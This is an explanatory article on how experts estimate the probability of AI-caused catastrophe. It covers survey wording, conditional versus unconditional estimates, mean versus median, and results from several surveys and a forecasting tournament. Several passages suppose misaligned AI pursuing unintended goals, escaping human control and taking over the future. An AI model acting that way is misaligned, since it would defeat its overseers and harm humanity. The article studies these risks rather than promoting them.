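# Expert estimates of the risk from advanced AI, and how they depend on safety effort

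## What is being estimated, and how are experts asked?

Expert estimates of the risk from advanced AI are the probabilities that researchers and forecasters give for AI causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People informally call such a probability "P(doom)" and often quote it without a date or conditions. In some of the scenarios behind these estimates, people use AI to build biological weapons or attack power grids. In others, an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended, and nobody manages to stop it. The estimates rest on judgment because no AI catastrophe of this size has happened yet.

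Researchers have collected these judgments since at least 2008, when a conference on global catastrophic risk produced estimates for several dangers, including superintelligent AI. Aird (2020) compiled these and many later estimates in a public database, and warned that it is often hard to tell what an estimator was estimating or which conditions they had in mind. For example, the AI entries include percentages for three different quantities, which cannot be substituted for one another: the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100; the chance that very capable AI has an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, with no date given; and the amount by which a failure to control AI lowers the expected value of the future.

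### Which harm, and by when

Some surveys describe the outcome broadly and leave respondents to interpret it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

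Other researchers set a threshold for how bad the outcome must be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare disasters, used numbers of deaths and survivors in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. For a later study, its researchers wanted a definition closer to permanent ruin, and one of them, who posts online as Jhrosenberg, has shared the one they chose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a far lower threshold in order to compare 24 different AI risks over a few years.

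| Elicitation | Name of the outcome | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or disempowerment | The respondent's own reading of the phrase | No date in two wordings, the next 100 years in a third |
| 2022 tournament (Hadshar) | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| 2022 tournament (Hadshar) | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
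| Later institute study (Jhrosenberg) | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a million years with world output under $1 trillion a year or population under 1 million | Beginning before 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy | Late 2025 to late 2030 |

Three of these rows use the word "catastrophe", each with a different meaning. The tournament's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is some 800 times the one million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. They say this makes comparison difficult. Their financial threshold of $100 billion is looser still, since an economy can lose that much without anyone dying. It was $10 billion in pilot testing, but they raised it because some of the risks on their list already do that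 much damage in a year. They also acknowledge that harms at the same level of their scale may not be equally bad. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Some comparisons are still safe. For any one consistent person, a broad outcome is at least as likely as a narrower outcome inside it, and an event is at least as likely by a late date as by an early one. So that person's probabilities must run in this order:

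P(extinction by 2050) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment by 2100)

The ordering fails when one outcome is not a subset of another. A future in which eight billion people live comfortably and forever under the control of machines fits the wording of Grace and colleagues. It is not a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, because nobody has died, or by the institute's later definition, because population and output stay high. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, counts dystopias as existential risks alongside extinction and irrecoverable collapse. A forecaster who thinks disempowerment is likely and extinction unlikely could therefore give a high answer to one study and a low answer to another without changing any beliefs.

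A question's conditions can also change when one team reuses another's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, used the question from Grace and colleagues but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered ranges instead of a blank for a number. The paper lists both changes among the likely reasons its figures differ from the earlier ones. A respondent might well take "unimpeded" to mean that no government intervenes, which is an assumption about safety effort.

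### Probability without a frequency

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish two meanings of probability. In the frequentist sense, a probability is how often something happens over many observations. This works acceptably for asteroid strikes and large volcanic eruptions, which leave traces that geologists can count, but not for human extinction. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that human extinction has never happened, so it has no observed frequency, and that it could not have happened, since nobody would be left to record it.

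These estimates are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten at random. The number is personal but not arbitrary, because it has to be consistent with the expert's other probabilities, and the expert should update it using Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives. In the simplest case, which compares two hypotheses, this means multiplying the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

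Suppose two people see a laboratory result that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. The first began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to about 3%. The second began at 20%, or 1 to 4, and moves to about 43%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates are still far apart. In most sciences, further evidence would gradually remove the effect of different starting points. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the starting point continues to matter a great deal.

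Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity from people who work on it, often as a probability distribution, and adds that it is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. The method is established in other fields, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) mention its use during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, in civil aviation safety, and in judging whether critical utilities would withstand an earthquake. In the version they describe, analysts give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Rowe and Beard doubt that this weighting can work for existential risk, because nobody has shown that experts who do well on short-term questions also do well on questions about unprecedented, distant events.

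So the AI estimates are elicited without the usual safeguard. Every source on the threat from AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest format is the one-off survey. Researchers send a questionnaire to a defined group, each person answers alone, and the researchers summarize the replies. The questionnaire can be very short. In the years before Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom and Müller wrote to the most cited people in the field, promising four multiple-choice questions that would take a few minutes (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave different wordings of a question to randomly chosen subsets to see how much the wording changed the answers. A survey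 reaches many people and keeps their answers fairly independent, which matters because errors cancel out only if people do not all make the same ones. But nobody has to defend a number or hear the case against it.

In a Delphi study, experts answer over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator shares the group's anonymous answers and the reasons people gave, and everyone may then revise. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that came only from misreading a definition. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Instead of giving a single probability for each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw histograms of the others' answers. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, which makes the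 ratings better informed but may also select the people most worried about each risk. Revision can also lead experts to move toward the group's answer just to conform.

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to make forecasts, usually for money. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, a 2022 tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, explaining their forecasts in writing and debating them for months. It is hard to pay for accuracy on whether humanity will survive to 2100, so the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring). Predicting other people's forecasts is a reasonable substitute for predicting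 the outcome only if those forecasts are collectively close to the truth. The tournament also included short-run questions that can be checked against events. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, none of them about human survival.

The last format is a written model, in which the author splits the catastrophe into parts and estimates each one separately. If every step in a chain must happen, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps, where each step's probability assumes that the earlier ones have occurred. Three steps at 50%, 40% and 25% give 5%. A fault tree, which safety engineers developed to trace how a system can fail, also allows for branches where any one of several causes is enough. Rowe and Beard cite a fault tree for a superintelligence disaster that has six conditions,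 all of which must hold. With a model like this, critics can see which number to dispute, and governments can see where they might break the chain. But the author may miss a path to disaster that nobody has thought of, and the inputs are usually still subjective. Beard and colleagues mention two teams who applied the same simple model to leaks from virus laboratories and got very different estimates.

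### Mean and median

A group's answers can be summarized by their median or their mean. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, or total divided by five, is 17.2%. The 70% answer accounts for most of that gap. If that expert had said 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

Answers about AI catastrophe tend to have this lopsided shape, because nobody can answer below zero and there is a lot of room above. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean, 17.2%, is the probability a reader should adopt if they think each of the five respondents is equally likely to be right. The spread of the answers is also useful, because neither figure shows that one person in the group is alarmed and another sees no risk. Beard and colleagues found that most surveys report the median.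 Grace and colleagues report both. The headline forecasts from the 2022 tournament are medians and the probabilities from Saeri and colleagues are means, so a comparison between those two mixes different summaries as well as different thresholds.

Medians can also give misleading results when multiplied, as Beard and colleagues warn. Suppose three people estimate the probability of a disaster that requires two steps. The first gives the steps 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 1%, and the third 90% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 0.5% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the median for each step, 50% and 10%, gives 5%, which matches none of their overall estimates.

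### What an estimate should state

Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe should also state which outcome it covers and by what date.

Estimates also differ in whether they assume that the AI gets built. In one question, Grace and colleagues explicitly asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. The answers are therefore conditional estimates. Someone who thinks such AI may never arrive, and who sees little danger without it, will give a higher estimate under this assumption than without it.

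The third is how much safety effort the estimate assumes, that is, the research, safeguards and laws that people will have put in place by then. Most estimators don't specify this. Beard and colleagues take such estimates to assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working against the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made, and they suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger. Rowe and Beard add that the forecast can change the effort. If a frightening estimate prompts governments to act, it may turn out too high as a result. Saeri and colleagues specified the level of effort by asking every question about severity twice, once with no additional measures against AI risk and once with "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want forecasters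 to build on conditional questions like these, since an official can't learn from a bare 20% whether a given policy would change it.

An estimate with all three might be a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists by 2050 and that safety spending and AI laws stay as they were in 2026.

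## Why do questions assume that advanced AI will be built?

An advanced AI system that nobody builds can't harm anyone. So a person who estimates the risk from such a system by some date T has to combine a judgment about whether anyone will build it by then with a judgment about how dangerous it would be:

P(harm from AI by T) = P(built by T) × P(harm by T, given built by T)

The left side is an unconditional estimate, and the last term is a conditional one. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds the AI by 2100, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they do. Ben's numbers are 95% and 5.3%. Ana is much less sure than Ben that the AI is coming, but she thinks it would be nearly twice as dangerous. Both pairs multiply to about 5%, so Ana and Ben would give about the same answer if a survey team asked only for the risk by 2100. If they learned for certain that the AI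 will exist by 2100, Ana's estimate would double to 10%, while Ben's would rise only to 5.3%.

This multiplication works only if the harm requires advanced AI. Otherwise, the estimate must also include the chance that nobody builds advanced AI and lesser systems cause the harm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats that chance as small, arguing that the AI systems of the time lacked the general abilities needed to transform the world, so the existential risk comes from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The assumption is weaker for smaller disasters, since a terrorist might get useful help with a biological weapon from a system well short of superintelligence. If Ana thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe even when nobody builds advanced AI, she should add half a percentage point to her 5%.

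### The number missing from the 2008 survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports estimates by participants at an Oxford conference of the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median estimates were a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, 5% of at least a billion, and 5% of human extinction. Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology also had a median extinction estimate of 5%, and no other single cause had a higher one. The median extinction estimates were 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, and 19% for extinction from any cause.

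Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how likely it was that anyone would build superintelligent AI by 2100. To convert an unconditional estimate of the risk into one that assumes the AI is built, a reader has to divide by that probability. Someone who gave a 5% chance of extinction and thought the AI had a 25% chance of being built must have put the risk at 20% if it was built. With a 50% chance of it being built, the risk would be 10%, and with a 90% chance it would be 5.6%. The same 5% answer could therefore mean that a person thinks superintelligence is unlikely but very dangerous, or nearly inevitable and fairly safe.

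Another survey can't reliably fill the gap. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at a different conference when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. But these were different people answering about a different kind of AI, and even within one group, dividing medians is as unreliable as multiplying them.

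Blank answers in the 2008 data cause a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded them but warned that some might have meant zero. If so, the true median was lower than 5%, and there is no way to tell whether those respondents thought superintelligence was impossible or harmless.

A much older poll has the same ambiguity. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Bostrom and Müller, about half of those who answered the question considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. Those who answered "negligible" may have thought that intelligent machines would stay under control, or that they would never be built.

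### A survey that assumed the AI exists

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller asked about timing and danger separately. They invited about 550 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, few of whom did technical work and many of whom doubted claims of easy progress;
- participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to its original goal of general AI;
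- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers;
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

Bostrom and Müller wanted a term not already associated with any camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as AI that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Grace and colleagues later gave the same term a stricter definition that covers every task. Bostrom and Müller later thought they should have clarified whether "most" meant the majority of professions or the professions in which most people work.

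Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. For the question about danger, they had to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist" and divide 100 percentage points among five descriptions of its overall long-run effect on humanity. The worst description was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | Most cited authors | All |
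|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 | 170 of 549 |
| Even chance of HLMI by (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Extremely good (mean) | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good (mean) | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| More or less neutral (mean) | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
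| On balance bad (mean) | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (mean) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

Overall, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and the chance of a bad outcome of either kind at 31%. Bostrom and Müller considered this reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence before it arrives.

The 18% depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their average was three times that of the most cited authors. Weighting each group equally would give 14%. The AGI group also expected more extreme results in both directions, putting 52% of their probability on the best and worst outcomes combined, compared with 28% for the most cited authors. They had attended conferences that Bostrom and Müller hosted or organized, so they knew who was running the survey. Bostrom and Müller describe the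 split as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account most of the AGI participants did technical work.

The same people also answered questions about timing, and those answers show roughly how much the assumption mattered. Only seven respondents (4%) said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said that it would never reach 90%. So most thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to be built eventually, provided that science continued without major disruption. For these respondents, dropping the assumption would lower the risk estimate by at most a tenth, for example from 18% to 16.2%.

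But the 18% figure isn't tied to a date. A respondent might have expected HLMI in 2040 and a catastrophe in 2140, so multiplying 18% by the chance of HLMI by 2040 does not give the risk of a catastrophe by 2040.

### Reasons for assuming that the AI exists

Evidence about when AI will arrive is mostly different from evidence about whether it will be dangerous, and beliefs about timing can change quickly. In 2021, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. By 2022 their estimate was 2037, and by 2023 it was 2033. Anyone who accepted these forecasts would have had to raise their unconditional estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2040, even if they had learned nothing new about the danger. A conditional estimate next to it would let readers see whether the belief about timing or the belief about danger had changed.

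*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly recommends separating the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the chance of doom all things considered. The reason it gives is that how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently people will handle it are fairly different questions.

Conditional estimates are also the right kind for someone deciding whether to build. A patient considering an operation wants to know how often people die after having it. Multiplying that figure by the chance that she has the operation wouldn't help her, because she is still deciding whether to have it. A company planning to train a superintelligence is in much the same position, as is a government that could stop it. Both also need an estimate of what will happen if the company doesn't build one, since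 someone else might.

The assumption also lets people answer even if they doubt that the AI is coming soon. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2300 should give a risk close to zero for 2100, however dangerous they think it would be. Collecting only this unconditional figure would make the researcher look unworried. Bostrom and Müller could include such people in their results on danger because they told all respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

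### What the assumption hides

A conditional estimate can't show the benefit of not building superintelligence. Suppose the chance that someone builds it by 2100 is 80%, and the chance of catastrophe if they do is 10%. The unconditional risk is 8%. If a treaty cuts the chance of building it to 40% without making the technology any safer, the unconditional risk falls to 4%, but the conditional estimate is still 10%.

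According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for decades, suggests asking people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, instead of asking for a probability. Possible answers include "Don't build it" and "nothing". Some commenters objected that policies usually reduce a risk without removing it. Anyone who names a policy would still have to say whether it lowers the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or something else, and so would still have to give the kind of probability Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

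Some people also have to imagine something they consider impossible or confused. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused to take the survey. He told Bostrom and Müller that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that even writing such a questionnaire showed bias. Bostrom and Müller pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, to find out whether people like Dreyfus were missing from the results. Three replied, too few to show whether they were, and these three mostly expected HLMI earlier than their groups had.

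Among those who replied, about 18% ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only two people said that its probability would never reach 10%. These answers are hard to reconcile, and some respondents may not have been picturing HLMI clearly when they later judged its effects.

A conditional probability is the chance that the outcome and the condition both occur, divided by the chance of the condition, so the formula gives no value if someone assigns the condition a probability of zero. If they assign it one in a thousand, an unconditional risk of 0.02% implies a conditional risk of 20%, and 0.05% implies 50%. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 0.02% and 0.05%, so a sceptic's conditional answer may be close to arbitrary.

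The last problem is that the arrival date is evidence about how people built the AI. Developers who build superintelligence by 2030 will probably have used techniques close to today's and had little time for safety research, while those who build it in 2090 may have used something else, after decades of study. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) invites forecasts of the risk for several arrival periods. One set of forecasts shown there, which may be a single user's, puts the risk at 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for the following two decades and 15% for the rest of the century.

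Suppose that Carla and Dev both accept those numbers and are both sure that AGI will arrive by 2100, but disagree about when.

| Arrival period | Risk if AGI arrives then | Carla's chance of arrival | Dev's chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 10% | 30% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall risk, given AGI by 2100 | | 39% | 21% |

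Carla's conditional estimate is nearly twice Dev's, even though they agree on how dangerous AGI would be at any given time. So conditioning on "built by 2100" only partly separates timing from danger. Conditioning on a narrower period works better, but respondents then have to answer more questions.

Those falling percentages also don't prove that delay makes AI safer. Perhaps AGI arrives late mainly in worlds where governments are cautious, and their caution, rather than the delay, lowers the risk. In that case, a delay caused by something else, such as a chip shortage, might help much less. An official choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if the government caused a delay, which may differ from what tends to happen in worlds where AI comes late.

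### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made a conditional claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Inside the book they attach conditions to it. The claim is about a superintelligence that some group builds using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", in the words that *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes. It makes no difference which company or group this is, or where. Soares gave much the same conditions in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, and spoke there of building it "anytime soon". As a probability, the claim is roughly this:

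P(everyone dies, given superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding) ≈ 1

Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict when dangerous AI will be built. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, they count the exact timing among the "hard calls" they don't pretend to be able to make. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that they see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but they also think it might be a decade away.

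A reader can therefore accept the book's claim almost entirely and still think that extinction by 2030 is unlikely. Someone who sees a 98% chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, and a 10% chance that anyone builds it by 2030, would put the risk of extinction by this route by 2030 at 9.8%. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that superintelligence is possible. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions their points that companies could automate AI research and that no law of physics keeps machines less capable than brains, but it describes their real focus as what would happen if engineers succeeded.

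Critics can accept the claim's conditions and dispute its probability, as the book review does when its author admits to being less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, or they can doubt that the conditions will hold. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* raised the second objection against any estimate that assumes present techniques, arguing that developers will be using different ones by the time they can build superintelligence. In the commenter's view, such an estimate might greatly overstate the real risk, and people would keep quoting it as a forecast. The book's claim partly avoids this objection because the word "remotely" extends it to methods that descend from today's. But that word also makes it hard to say how much methods would have to change before the claim no longer applied.

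*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on developing superintelligence. This is consistent with its title, which gives the outcome if someone builds superintelligence but not the chance that someone will. A ban would lower that chance.

### The chance of a scenario, given a catastrophe

Questions can also assume that a catastrophe has already happened and ask about its cause. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been the cause. Of the 135 people who received the survey, 75 replied.

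The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. None of these is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They are shares of whatever that risk is:

P(scenario, given catastrophe) = P(scenario and catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe)

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both attribute 12% of that risk to the same scenario. The scenario's probability would then be 0.12% for the first researcher and 6% for the second. Metaculus has a similar question about whether AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and it displays a forecast of 27%. If a global catastrophe had a 10% chance, the risk from AI failure would be 2.7%.

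Shares like these are useful for choosing what to study. Respondents in 2021 disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. In three of the five scenarios, misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, took control of the future. The median respondent gave those three a combined share of 50%. Respondents' confidence was generally low, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

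The survey also used an unusually broad definition of an AI catastrophe, which included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would cover a nuclear war in 2050 if a safe AGI could have prevented it but nobody had built one. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but should have made this clear in the instructions. Because this definition counts catastrophes that happen when AI isn't built, multiplying the chance that it is built by the danger if it is built no longer gives the total probability.

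### Near dates and distant dates

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 post by Isaac King, lists several meanings that people give to the term, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives. How much this confusion matters depends on the date and on how soon the speaker expects the AI. The gap between a conditional and an unconditional estimate is:

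conditional − unconditional = conditional × (1 − P(built by T))

When a person is nearly certain that someone will build the AI by the date in question, the last factor is close to zero, and so is the gap. Two forecasters might both put the risk at 10% if the AI exists by that date, even though one expects it to take a long time and the other expects it fairly soon.

| | Chance built by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Gap, in points | Chance built by 2100 | Risk by 2100 | Gap, in points |
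|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI late | 2% | 0.2% | 9.8 | 60% | 6% | 4 |
| Expects AI soon | 20% | 2% | 8 | 98% | 9.8% | 0.2 |

The gap for 2100 shrinks from 4 points to almost nothing when the forecaster expects AI sooner. The gap for 2030 falls only from 9.8 points to 8, because even the forecaster who expects AI soon thinks it will probably arrive after 2030. The 2030 gap would close only if the forecaster were almost sure of AI by then.

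The table probably overstates the risk by 2030, because it uses the same conditional risk, 10%, for both dates. An AI built in 2029 would have only a year or so to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, so the conditional risk should usually be lower for the earlier date. How much lower depends on how soon a catastrophe would follow once the AI was built. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that in the classic scenarios, where a single AI rapidly becomes more powerful than everyone else, nearly all of the danger comes in the first few years after AGI. If the danger builds up gradually, a short deadline excludes most of it.

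The same discussion gives the example of someone who thinks that today's language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to control when it comes. This person could, without contradiction, give a high chance of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. If they say that their P(doom) is 40% without giving a date, they will badly mislead a listener who is worried about the next few years.

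## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

Survey teams can avoid this kind of misunderstanding by asking everyone the same written question, with its date and conditions stated, but they still have to choose which question to ask. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Their support for that policy doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 40% might favour a slowdown, but so might one who puts it at 2% and finds that intolerable.

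Opinion may have shifted, though. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked researchers in October 2023 which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The two results don't show how large any shift has been, because a person may want the leading companies to slow down without wanting the whole field to.

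### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The main source for AI researchers' probability estimates is a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most commonly quoted figures come from the 2023 survey. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results should be out soon.

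Through 2022, the team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and that year it got 738 replies. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and collected the names of people who had published at any of the six in the previous year. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%), but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Before the main mailing, the team offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

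To cover more topics in about 15 minutes, the team showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On several topics, it also randomly chose which wording each person saw, so if groups that saw different wordings give clearly different answers, the wording is the likely cause.

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years because the others received one of two similar questions. This design led some readers to conclude, mistakenly, that the others had skipped the question. About 95% of all respondents answered one of the three questions, and 97% answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

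### Four wordings of the question about risk

The question about HLMI closely follows the one Bostrom and Müller used a decade earlier. In both, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100 points among five outcomes. For the other three wordings, respondents gave a single probability and were not told that anyone builds HLMI. Between 655 and 1,321 people answered each of these three.

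| Outcome | Stated assumption | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 655–1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | None | 655–1,321 | 10% | 19.4% |
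| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | None | 655–1,321 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two medians are identical, although only one of the estimates is conditional. The multiplication rule predicts this for someone who is almost sure that HLMI is coming. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% if HLMI exists, and the chance that it ever exists at 90%, should put the overall risk at 4.5%, which most people would round to 5%.

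The means are harder to explain, because the mean is 16.2% without the assumption that HLMI exists and 9% with it. Removing the assumption should lower an estimate or leave it about the same, unless the respondent sees a lot of danger in lesser systems. The most likely reason for the higher mean is that the questions differ in other ways. "Disempowerment" appears in only one of them, and a respondent who imagines people living comfortably under the control of machines might call that "on balance bad" in the HLMI question. Respondents also divided 100 points among five outcomes in one question and gave a single number in the other, and the answer format can change such estimates a great deal. A phrase like "future advanced AI systems" may also lead people to assume that the AI exists without being told to.

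So the assumption may still affect the estimates, even though the medians match. To measure its effect, a survey team would have to ask everyone about the same outcome in the same format, and add the assumption for a random half of the respondents.

How much the assumption matters depends on when researchers expect the AI, and their answers differ by decades depending on the wording of the question. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group was asked about every *occupation* instead, and its combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues call this surprising, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and they don't know what causes the gap. If the first forecast is right, someone will very probably build such AI within a century, and the assumption hardly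 matters. If the second is right, the chance that such AI will exist by 2123 is only a little better than even, so a 10% risk if it exists would mean an overall risk of little more than 5% by that date.

The median answer to the wording about loss of control is 10%, twice that of the broader wording. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to picture. The difference is also smaller than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the two means differ by only 3.2 points.

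The 100-year limit, by contrast, made little difference. The mean estimate with the limit was 89% of the mean without it, so researchers either think most of the danger falls within the next century or paid little attention to the limit.

Responses varied widely around all four medians. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% of respondents considered good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

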